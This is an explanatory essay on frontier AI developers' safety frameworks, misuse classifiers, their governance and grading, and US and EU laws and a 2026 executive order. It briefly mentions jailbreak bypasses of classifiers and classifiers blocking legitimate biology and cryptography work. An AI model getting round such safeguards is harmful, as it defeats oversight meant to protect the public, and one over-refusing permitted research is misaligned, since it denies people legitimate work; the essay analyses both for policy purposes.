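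Anthropic's commitment is the most definite of the three because it sets a minimum standard for the classifiers. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, Anthropic promises equally strong protection over a wider range of uses. But the policy has no threshold for hacking, so the cyber safeguards on the Fable models, which caused most of the disputes of 2026, go beyond what it specifically requires.

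### Who decides whether the safeguards are good enough

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. Internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, colleagues criticise it, and these two approve it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must also approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

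Anthropic must get outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. A third party also checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good. In the rest of the industry, Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks leave it unclear who has the final say.

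Companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes that it had completed a round of capability tests three days late. The new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic sensibly wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, but it did not need a regulator's approval to make the change.

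In February 2026, Anthropic made a much larger change to its policy, which had previously committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay a model for safety reasons only when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. This promise applies only to models that can automate AI research. The policy would not oblige Anthropic to hold back a model that could help make biological weapons but couldn't automate AI research, even if the model's safeguards proved too weak. The company says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

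Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* accepts that it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep promises the company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points are reasonable, but a promise that depends on what competitors do is least reliable when competition is intense.

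Anthropic has since voluntarily held models back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Johnson describes a six-week delay to a release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training. Either way, the company gave up revenue because of a weakness that no outsider had exposed. Amodei presents Anthropic's steps as voluntary and wants legislation that would let a federal body decide when a pause is warranted.

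OpenAI responded differently when a model crossed its highest threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company announced in September that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. It still planned to release the model broadly, but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Restricting access may well have served the purpose of the halt that OpenAI promised in 2025. But outsiders could not have predicted this response from the promise, and predictability is much of the point of publishing a framework.

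### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% if it didn't mention a subject, 50% if it covered the subject moderately well, and 100% if its coverage was exemplary. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

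Anthropic came first overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. On deployment measures, the study's term for safeguards against misuse, these three companies shared the top score of 40%, while the other nine scored between 10% and 30%. Each of the three got 50% for defining its safeguards precisely but only 25% for showing that they were sufficient. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described any process for outsiders to verify their safeguards, and both made it optional.

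These grades measure what companies wrote, so a company with strong safeguards and a vague document would score badly. Companies also don't always do what they wrote. According to the study, xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. The standard was deliberately demanding, and even a framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored only 54%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic's grade is for its May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten.

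No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and none scored above 10% on this criterion. Developers could set such targets, because testers already measure jailbreak success rates and how many hours experts need to break the safeguards. Without a target, a company can describe any result as adequate.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring safeguards. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risks to assess and mitigate them. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. A developer that did nothing about a serious risk would be breaking the law, but neither the Act nor the code prescribes a particular classifier or a maximum jailbreak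 rate.

American state laws mainly require developers to publish a plan. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks that also cover models they use only internally. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes a similar law for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require them.

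| Law | Main duties | Dates | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; code signatories give the AI Office a framework | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026, under the Act as adopted in 2024 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
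| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, with annual independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Includes the audits |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The largest developers earn far more, so the fine alone is unlikely to change what they do, though the bad publicity might. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. If a framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, a prosecutor would struggle to show that the developer had broken it.

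An audit could do more than a fine if it caught something like the eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's biological classifiers.

### The executive order of June 2026

The US federal government has chosen a voluntary system. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they share it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.

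According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order does not require any safeguards, and the classified test measures what a model can do rather than how well its developer controls it. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's alert, points out that the order creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline. Developers that saw this would have good reason to take part in the voluntary review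 and fix any weaknesses officials found, even though no law required them to.

### Safeguards against breaking encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them. They were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

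Safeguards on internal models are unusual because they restrict a company's own staff as well as its customers. They make sense here, since the models that found the weaknesses had not been released.

It is unclear how much the government influenced this decision. The companies had consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. However, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputed claims that it had asked AI companies to pause research into encryption. The companies also had their own reasons, because they rely on the same cryptography as everyone else. They now plan to finish moving their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

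The new safeguards will be difficult to design. As the companies acknowledge, people come to trust a cryptographic system because it survives repeated attempts to break it, so attacking such systems is a normal part of a cryptographer's job. A classifier that blocked every attack would block much of the field's work. The joint statement gives no target for false positives and no measure of how well the safeguards should resist a determined user. It also doesn't mention exemptions for vetted cryptographers, which would be an obvious way to reduce the damage.

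### Visible blocking and measured protection

These pressures may reward companies for being seen to block things, whether or not the blocking prevents much harm. The state laws give this criticism some support. They punish companies for departing from their own plans but set no minimum for those plans, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the plans vague. Suppose one developer promises that its classifiers will withstand expert attackers for 100 hours, and tests show that they last 80. That developer has broken its promise and could face a fine. Another developer promises only "robust safeguards", and an expert gets past them in ten minutes. Its protection is much weaker, but it hasn't clearly broken its promise.

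Government intervention can have a similar effect. After the export controls, officials could easily see that Anthropic's new classifier stopped the reported bypass, but judging whether the public was any safer was much harder.

Customers and researchers also push back against restrictions, as they did over Fable 5's blocked biology questions and hidden limits. So commercial pressure and concern for reputation don't always lead developers to block more, but they don't reward measured protection either.

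Published commitments can encourage developers to measure their safeguards if they are specific enough. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined findings of everyone in its bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties run against its biological classifiers between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had committed to a deadline and a comparison that it could have failed to meet.

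The criticism therefore applies most strongly to the state laws. Legislators could fix much of the problem by requiring each framework to include standard measurements of the kind GovAI has recommended. The auditors who start work in Illinois in 2028 would then have numbers to check.
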